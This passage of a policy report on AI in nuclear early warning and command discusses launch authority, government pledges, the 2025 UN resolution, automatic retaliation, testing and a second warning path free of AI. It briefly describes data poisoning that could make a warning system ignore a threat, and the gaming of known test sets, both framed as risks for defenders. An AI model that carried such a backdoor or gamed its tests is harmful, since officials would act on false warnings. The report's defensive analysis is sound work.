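Defenders of sole authority reply that requiring a second approval could block a response to a real attack, especially if the attack had killed the second official or cut communications. Naming substitutes would reduce that risk, but reaching them would take up some of the few minutes available. The rule could also be limited to launches on warning, before any warhead had exploded. The president could then still retaliate alone after an explosion, using surviving submarines. This version would weaken deterrence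 the least, and it covers the situation in which a false alarm is most dangerous.

Russian practice suggests that several people can share part of the process. If Podvig's reconstruction is right, the president and two senior defence officials must agree before they issue the preliminary command. However, the president appoints the other two, so they may not feel free to object.

### Could states agree on a common standard?

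The American requirement for NATO allies is the closest thing to an international reliability standard for nuclear personnel. It works because the weapons belong to the United States, which can refuse access to an ally that does not comply. No state has similar power over Russia, China or India.

States could promise to screen their crews, require two people to validate a warning and run drills that include false alarms. They could exchange training syllabuses, or figures like those in the Pentagon's annual reports on how many people it certifies and removes. But outsiders could check only that a programme existed on paper. Foreign inspectors with a few documents would have little chance of detecting misconduct, since commanders at Malmstrom, who had full access to their own officers and test records, failed to notice up to two years of cheating.

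Civil nuclear power has a more promising precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the companies that run nuclear plants formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members send teams to visit one another's plants and keep the findings confidential. Reactor operators have little to lose from such visits, but a nuclear-armed state would worry that visitors to its warning centre could learn how to deceive it.

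Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched missile-warning data together at a base in Colorado, in case computer date errors produced a false alarm. Officers from rival countries could do something similar now with an invented warning system and old, declassified alarms, which would reveal little about either side's current equipment. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting talks on AI and nuclear command with such confidence-building measures and shared terminology, before attempting more ambitious agreements.

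## Rules and technical safeguards for AI in nuclear systems

The United States, Britain, France and China have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of the warning chain they cover, and none is a treaty.

### What governments have promised

The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review included the first explicit pledge about AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, described its origins to Schneider. In 2021, a national commission on AI led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt recommended restricting AI in such decisions. McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a pledge, and he remembers that Defense Department officials found the idea odd. He thinks it got into the review almost because officials had more important things to argue about.

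Under that sentence, a human must stay in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" matters most for false alarms, because a missile warning informs the president's decision. But the review does not define "critical". The Space Force's proposed filter would remove false tracks before any officer saw them, which would break the pledge if removing a track counts as a critical action. Otherwise, the pledge allows software to control what officers see.

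Britain and France made similar commitments later in 2022. They and the United States repeated these commitments in October 2025, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) at the United Nations. They promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This is good evidence that the second Trump administration has kept the substance of Joe Biden's pledge.

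The understanding between the United States and China is narrower. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That wording does not cover the information a leader bases that decision on. Vaddi would not call it an agreement, because the two governments only included the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. He still counts it as a success, and McGuire points out that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

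Congress stated a related policy in Section 1638 of the defence legislation for fiscal year 2025, which is quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Under this policy, the use of AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use. The quoted text sets no technical standard and bans no particular system. The human steps it protects come after the president's decision, so they would work normally even if the president had ordered a launch because of a false alarm.

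Russia has made no comparable public pledge. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome one from both China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China made a partial pledge six months later. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023), which drew on confidential talks among experts from the five major nuclear powers, found that all five states, including Russia, stressed human oversight of nuclear decisions. It was unclear how far they meant the same thing by it. Russian doctrine leaves the decision to the president but does not specify what software may do before the president decides.

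### The UN resolution and the votes against it

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, led by Mexico. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states "demand" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. They also urge nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding, and it does not forbid AI in these systems or mention early warning.

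The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, list the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. They also summarise the reasons:

- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had discussed it among themselves.
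- The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan wanted the text to cover risks beyond command systems, and to recognise that states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose.

The complaint about benefits has some merit, because the only benefits the resolution mentions are for disarmament and for risk reduction that supports disarmament, not for better warning. Switzerland voted in favour but said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had given up much of a more ambitious draft and that the nuclear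 states "still elected to turn their back".

Even so, the lack of praise for AI is a weak reason for Britain, France and the United States to reject a demand so close to their own pledge. Mennesson and Harjani suspect that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, even through a non-binding text. The American vote also fits a wider change of policy. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US government said the text risked leading towards "a global governance regime" for the technology.

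The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for 2026. Outside the Assembly, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control of all nuclear weapons on 4 December 2026, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. In their declaration, reported in WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), they listed early warning systems among the places where AI could raise the risk.

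### What the pledges still allow

The table applies the two main wordings to specific uses of AI. The governments have not published their own interpretations, so the entries are inferred from the text.

| Use of AI | "Decision to use nuclear weapons" (US–China) | "Informing and executing" (US, Britain, France) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a launch as an attack | Allowed | A human must take part if the step is critical |
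| Summarising intelligence about an adversary | Allowed | Probably allowed, unless officials consider the summary critical |
| Ranking strike options | Allowed | A human must take part if the step is critical |
| Sending bomber crews to their aircraft | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Choosing individual targets after a launch order | Unclear | A human must probably take part |
| Ordering a launch | Forbidden | Forbidden |

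A false alarm could pass through the first four rows without breaking the US–China understanding. A classifier could mislabel a research rocket as a missile, and a language model could give the briefing staff a false report that the adversary had been preparing for war. The president's decision would still be free and fully human, but it would be based on both errors.

McGuire thinks pledges should focus on the decision to use nuclear weapons. He calls "no AI in NC3" a "profoundly wrong" summary of the American policy, because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative considers such pledges important but insufficient. She writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or had so little time that they needed AI to keep up. The two views are compatible. A ban on AI throughout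 nuclear command would rule out useful tools, such as software that predicts equipment failures. But if AI is allowed in early warning, a pledge about the final decision gives little protection against false alarms, so other rules must provide it.

The pledges are also vague about what happens after a leader orders a strike. Vaddi imagines a president approving a general strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find their own targets. He says no American nuclear delivery system works this way now, but such a system might look attractive in 30 years. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future. American officials have worried that Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, could cause an accident.

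### The case for automatic retaliation

Some strategists want more automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system that would guarantee retaliation, because faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president no time to respond. Their proposed AI system would detect an attack and carry out responses the president had chosen in advance.

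A guarantee of retaliation could, in principle, make false alarms less dangerous, because a leader who knows that the other side cannot escape a response has less reason to hurry. The benefit depends on what triggers the system. One that waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with leaders, as Perimeter's conditions required, would not react to a false radar track. But Lowther and McGiffin worry about speed, and a system that had to fire before the warheads landed would have to act on sensor data. It would launch on warning without giving the president a chance to doubt the warning. The United States also has submarines that can retaliate after an attack, so it needs such a system less than a state whose forces might not survive.

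Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, explain that it is hard to threaten another nuclear power believably, because carrying out the threat would bring nuclear retaliation and break a strong norm against using the weapons. Automation could make the threat easier to believe by removing a leader's chance to reconsider. Game theorists call this tying one's hands, and the usual illustration is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

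Schwartz and Horowitz ran a survey experiment with members of the British Parliament and the British public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, participants found it more credible and were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call such automated systems "incredibly dangerous" and present the result as a warning that an aggressor might be tempted to build one.

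The experiment is good evidence about how people react to a threat they have read about. A real government would have the harder job of proving that the system existed, was switched on and could not be switched off. Its opponents might treat the threat as a bluff, attack the system's sensors or build a system of their own, and a survey cannot show which they would do. Members of Parliament in a hypothetical crisis may also be more or less willing to give way than a prime minister in a real one.

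The greatest objection to an automatic launch system is that the threat is credible because nobody can stop the launch, so a false signal that triggered it would start a nuclear war. Suppose a false signal convincing enough to trigger the system occurs on average once in 20 years. Arming the system for a 30-day crisis would then carry about a 1 in 240 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and leaving it armed permanently would make an accidental launch likely within a few decades. These figures are illustrative, and false signals may be more common in a crisis. An off switch would reduce the danger, but an opponent who knew about it would find the threat less credible.

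### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent check of how nuclear systems could be used by accident, by mistake or without authorisation. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, led one for the United States in the early 1990s. Congress ordered another in its defence legislation for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold these reviews periodically and to cover the use of AI in them.

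Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions on which earlier reviews may have relied: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before use. A review that took this argument seriously would begin by mapping where AI output enters the warning chain, including output from systems outside the chain. For each entry point, the reviewers would ask who uses the output, what other information that person has, and what happens if the output is wrong. Such a map might have helped in the case of the Chinese ship, where a chatbot's claim reached commanders as an ordinary intelligence report.

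A review would cost little compared with the weapons. Access would be harder to arrange, because reviewers need clearance to see almost everything while being independent enough to criticise the people who gave it to them. A full list of weaknesses would also be very valuable to an enemy, so most findings would have to stay secret, and the public could not tell whether anyone had acted on them. Periodic reviews also go out of date quickly when developers keep updating the software, so it would be sensible to repeat the relevant part whenever a model, its training data or its sensors change substantially.

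### Sorting uses by consequence

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard framework for evaluating AI before it enters American nuclear systems, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation or weaken deterrence. AI for early warning and decision support would get the strictest checks, while software that models how warheads age would get lighter ones, although it could leak secrets. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply the framework. That office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates American nuclear programmes and now has no members who specialise in AI.

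Saltini proposed that the nuclear powers score AI models for risk and agree on a moratorium on the riskiest kinds, such as large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. No such moratorium exists.

Rules for AI in nuclear systems should start with the consequences of an error rather than the type of model. Very simple equipment in a critical place caused the false alarms of June 1980, and a language model that sorts maintenance manuals could make many mistakes without causing one. The type of model still matters once officials have identified a dangerous use, because it affects how well anyone can test the system.

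The framework has two weaknesses. First, Strategic Command would help judge tools that it wants to adopt, which gives it a reason to rate them as safe. An outside body with the power to refuse approval would be a stronger check, though it would slow adoption. Second, a tool's risk category can change when its output is used for something new, even if the software stays the same. For example, an intelligence summary rated as low-risk could later support a judgment about a missile warning. Officials would therefore have to rate the route that information takes as well as the software that produces it.

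A moratorium would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once distinguished a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable instrument can show what a neural network will do, and a state could replace the software after the inspectors had left. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that formal arms control for AI may be premature and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than limits.

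### Testing on rare and corrupted data

False alarms tend to come from unusual data, which ordinary tests leave out. A better test would include past cases of this kind, such as the moon rising over a radar, sunlight reflected by high cloud, a research rocket on a missile-like path and a training tape fed into a live warning system. Testers could also corrupt good data by freezing one sensor's readings, deleting another's or replacing random digits. The system should then report that something is wrong, or at least lower its confidence.

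An AI model and its operator can each perform well alone but badly together. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing them together in conditions close to real use, such as when operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. It also recommends simulated attacks on the system to see how the software and its users react.

Corrupted training data is harder to find. If an attacker poisoned the data to make a system ignore one specific threat, as Mennesson and Harjani fear, random tests would almost certainly miss the tampering. The main protection would have to be controlling who can add to the training data and recording where it came from.

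Very low error rates are also hard to verify by testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes fewer than one error in a million cases, testers would need about three million independent cases without a single error. Simulated cases are easy to generate, but they are not independent if they all come from the same simulator and share its mistakes. Developers may also tune a system to pass a known set of unusual cases, so testers should keep some cases secret from them. Passing such tests shows that a system can handle known kinds of unusual cases, but it cannot establish that the system is safe against new ones.

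### Keeping one warning path free of AI

*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025), a commentary for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, recommends that early warning should still work without AI and that decision-makers should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. One way to do this is to send sensor data to the command posts along two paths, one using machine learning and the other using fixed rules and separate computers. Officers had something like the second path in 1979 and 1980, when they could see some sensor data directly.

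The paths will sometimes disagree, and the arrangement's value depends largely on the rule for handling those disagreements. Suppose each path detects 95 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 100, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Real attacks missed | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One path alone | 5% | 1 in 100 |
| Act if either path reports an attack | 0.25% | About 1 in 50 |
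| Act only if both paths report an attack | About 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

Different actions call for different rules. A report from either path could justify an easily reversed precaution, while officers could require reports from both before telling the president that they have high confidence that an attack is under way. The figures are illustrative and assume the two paths are more independent than they would be in real systems. Both paths would take data from the same sensors, so a faulty satellite could cause errors in both.

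An AI-free path would be expensive, since the government would have to maintain two systems and train people on both. Officers might also stop paying attention to the older system if it raised more false alarms. Supporters of AI could object that new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles that change course, may be too hard for fixed rules to track. In that case, requiring both paths to agree would hold back a correct warning. This is a real drawback, but a president should also be slowest to launch when the evidence is a small number of missiles that only one system detects.

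Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would cost less than a separate path and would limit the effect of errors in any one dataset. It would help less if the datasets had the same gaps, as they might because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack.

### What officers see and what software can trigger

Besides the raw sensor data, officers need to know how uncertain the software's conclusion is. A confidence score of 95 percent is more useful if the display also shows how often conclusions with that score were correct in tests, whether the present data differs from the test data, and which sensors have not yet reported. The score alone does not show whether the software has processed anything similar before.

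This uncertainty has to reach the president. The display achieves little if the officer's screen shows "probable launch, unfamiliar signature, no radar data" but the president hears "satellites have detected a launch". A standard briefing script with one sentence on what is missing would help. However, more information takes longer to read and explain, and a president with seven minutes to decide cannot study error rates. Most of the detail should therefore stay with the watch officers, who need to pass on only the doubts that could change the decision.

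Another measure is to limit what an AI output can trigger. Engineers could let the software write to a screen but not connect it to the systems that raise alerts or send orders. Some equipment can enforce this physically by letting data travel in only one direction. By contrast, a project that the Defense Innovation Unit advertised in September 2026 sought software that can feed automated command-and-control systems directly. That may be reasonable for missile defence, where an interceptor has to launch within minutes and a mistake wastes an interceptor, but the same feed should not raise the readiness of nuclear forces.

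Keeping warning computers disconnected from weapons is not enough if standing orders require officers to act on the computers' warnings. During a false alarm in June 1980, officers following such orders sent bomber crews to start their engines. Limits on automated action therefore have to cover orders that leave people no choice. These limits would cause some delay, which could matter for bombers on a runway during a real attack. Commanders could accept that delay more easily if the first precautions were small and ended automatically unless an officer renewed them.

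There is little public information on how far any government has adopted these technical measures, beyond the American rule that the armed services must certify software for nuclear operations.

### Making any false alarm less dangerous

Better software can reduce the number of false alarms but cannot eliminate them. Other measures would give leaders more time or more information to recognise a mistake. Several are decades old, and they work the same way whether the error comes from AI, a faulty computer chip or radar signals reflected off the moon.

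| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ending reliance on launch on warning | Not adopted; the United States keeps the option, and Russian doctrine allows for it | Leaders can still launch before any warhead explodes |
| US–Russian notice of missile launches | Agreement of 1988, with no expiry date | Does not cover research rockets |
| Hague Code of Conduct on missile and space launches | In operation since 2002, politically binding only | China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined |
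| Indian–Pakistani notice of missile tests | Signed in 2005; unclear how well it has held since the fighting of 2025 | Covers only ballistic missiles |
| Permanent US–Russian centre for sharing warning data | Agreed in 2000, never opened | No continuous exchange |
| Hotlines | Exist between Washington and Moscow, Washington and Beijing, and India and Pakistan | Nobody has to answer |

Ending reliance on launch on warning would reduce the risk from false warnings the most, because it removes the deadline for resolving an alarm. Under the formula of Barrett and colleagues, about 14 percent of alarms remain unresolved after seven minutes, and less than one in ten million after an hour. The exact one-hour figure means little, since some faults take days to trace, but officers could recognize a false alarm without finding the fault once they saw that no warheads had exploded.

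A government can stop relying on launching under attack by itself, without a treaty or verification. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, but he kept the option. Congress has repeatedly forbidden the Pentagon to spend money on lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles. This prevents the Pentagon from making a quick launch physically harder, though a president can still decide to wait.

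The main objection to waiting is that the United States could lose most of its silo missiles and perhaps its leaders, and that an enemy who expected this might be more tempted to attack. Submarines greatly weaken the argument about missiles. The argument about leaders is stronger, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody with authority can reach them. Waiting therefore requires command posts and communications that can survive an attack, which is a better reason to spend money on NC3 than getting warnings a few seconds sooner.

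Launch notification requires almost no money or effort. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia tell each other at least 24 hours before they launch an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and give the launch area and the planned area of impact. In 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, it said it would continue to give these notifications. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START expired in February 2026. The 1988 agreement is separate and did not end with it.

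A launch notice helps only if it reaches the operator watching the screen. As far as Podvig can tell, Norway's notice in 1995 did not. A simple and useful software feature in a modern warning system could load notices automatically and show them beside any matching track. The software should not delete the track, because an attacker could announce a test to disguise a real launch. Notices also cannot help with accidental launches, such as the Indian cruise missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, so it would not have required notice even if India had fired the missile intentionally.

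Shared warning data could help with unannounced launches. If a Russian radar reported an attack, officers in a joint centre could ask what American satellites had seen. Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed in 2000 to build such a centre in Moscow, following a temporary one in Colorado, but practical disputes and then worsening relations stopped the project. Russia would be unlikely to trust an American assurance that no American missiles were coming. The data would be more persuasive if Russian officers had watched the same feed for years and knew how it behaved, but that access would also show them what the satellites could not see.

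States can use hotlines to explain an event when sensors have reported it correctly but the data doesn't show what it means. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and in May 2025 Indian and Pakistani military commanders used theirs to arrange a ceasefire. Higgins wants nuclear powers to strengthen crisis channels and adapt them to mistakes involving AI. It would also help if states had a prepared message for admitting that their software had raised an alert by mistake and listing the forces they were standing down.

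The weakness of hotlines is more political than technical. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, and in 2022 India took two days to publicly explain the missile it had accidentally fired into Pakistan. A call is also unlikely to resolve a warning that gives a president seven minutes to decide, since the other side would deny an attack whether or not it had launched one. A call is more likely to help in the hours when one country's precautions begin to alarm the other, when the caller can offer a visible step such as having bombers shut down their engines.
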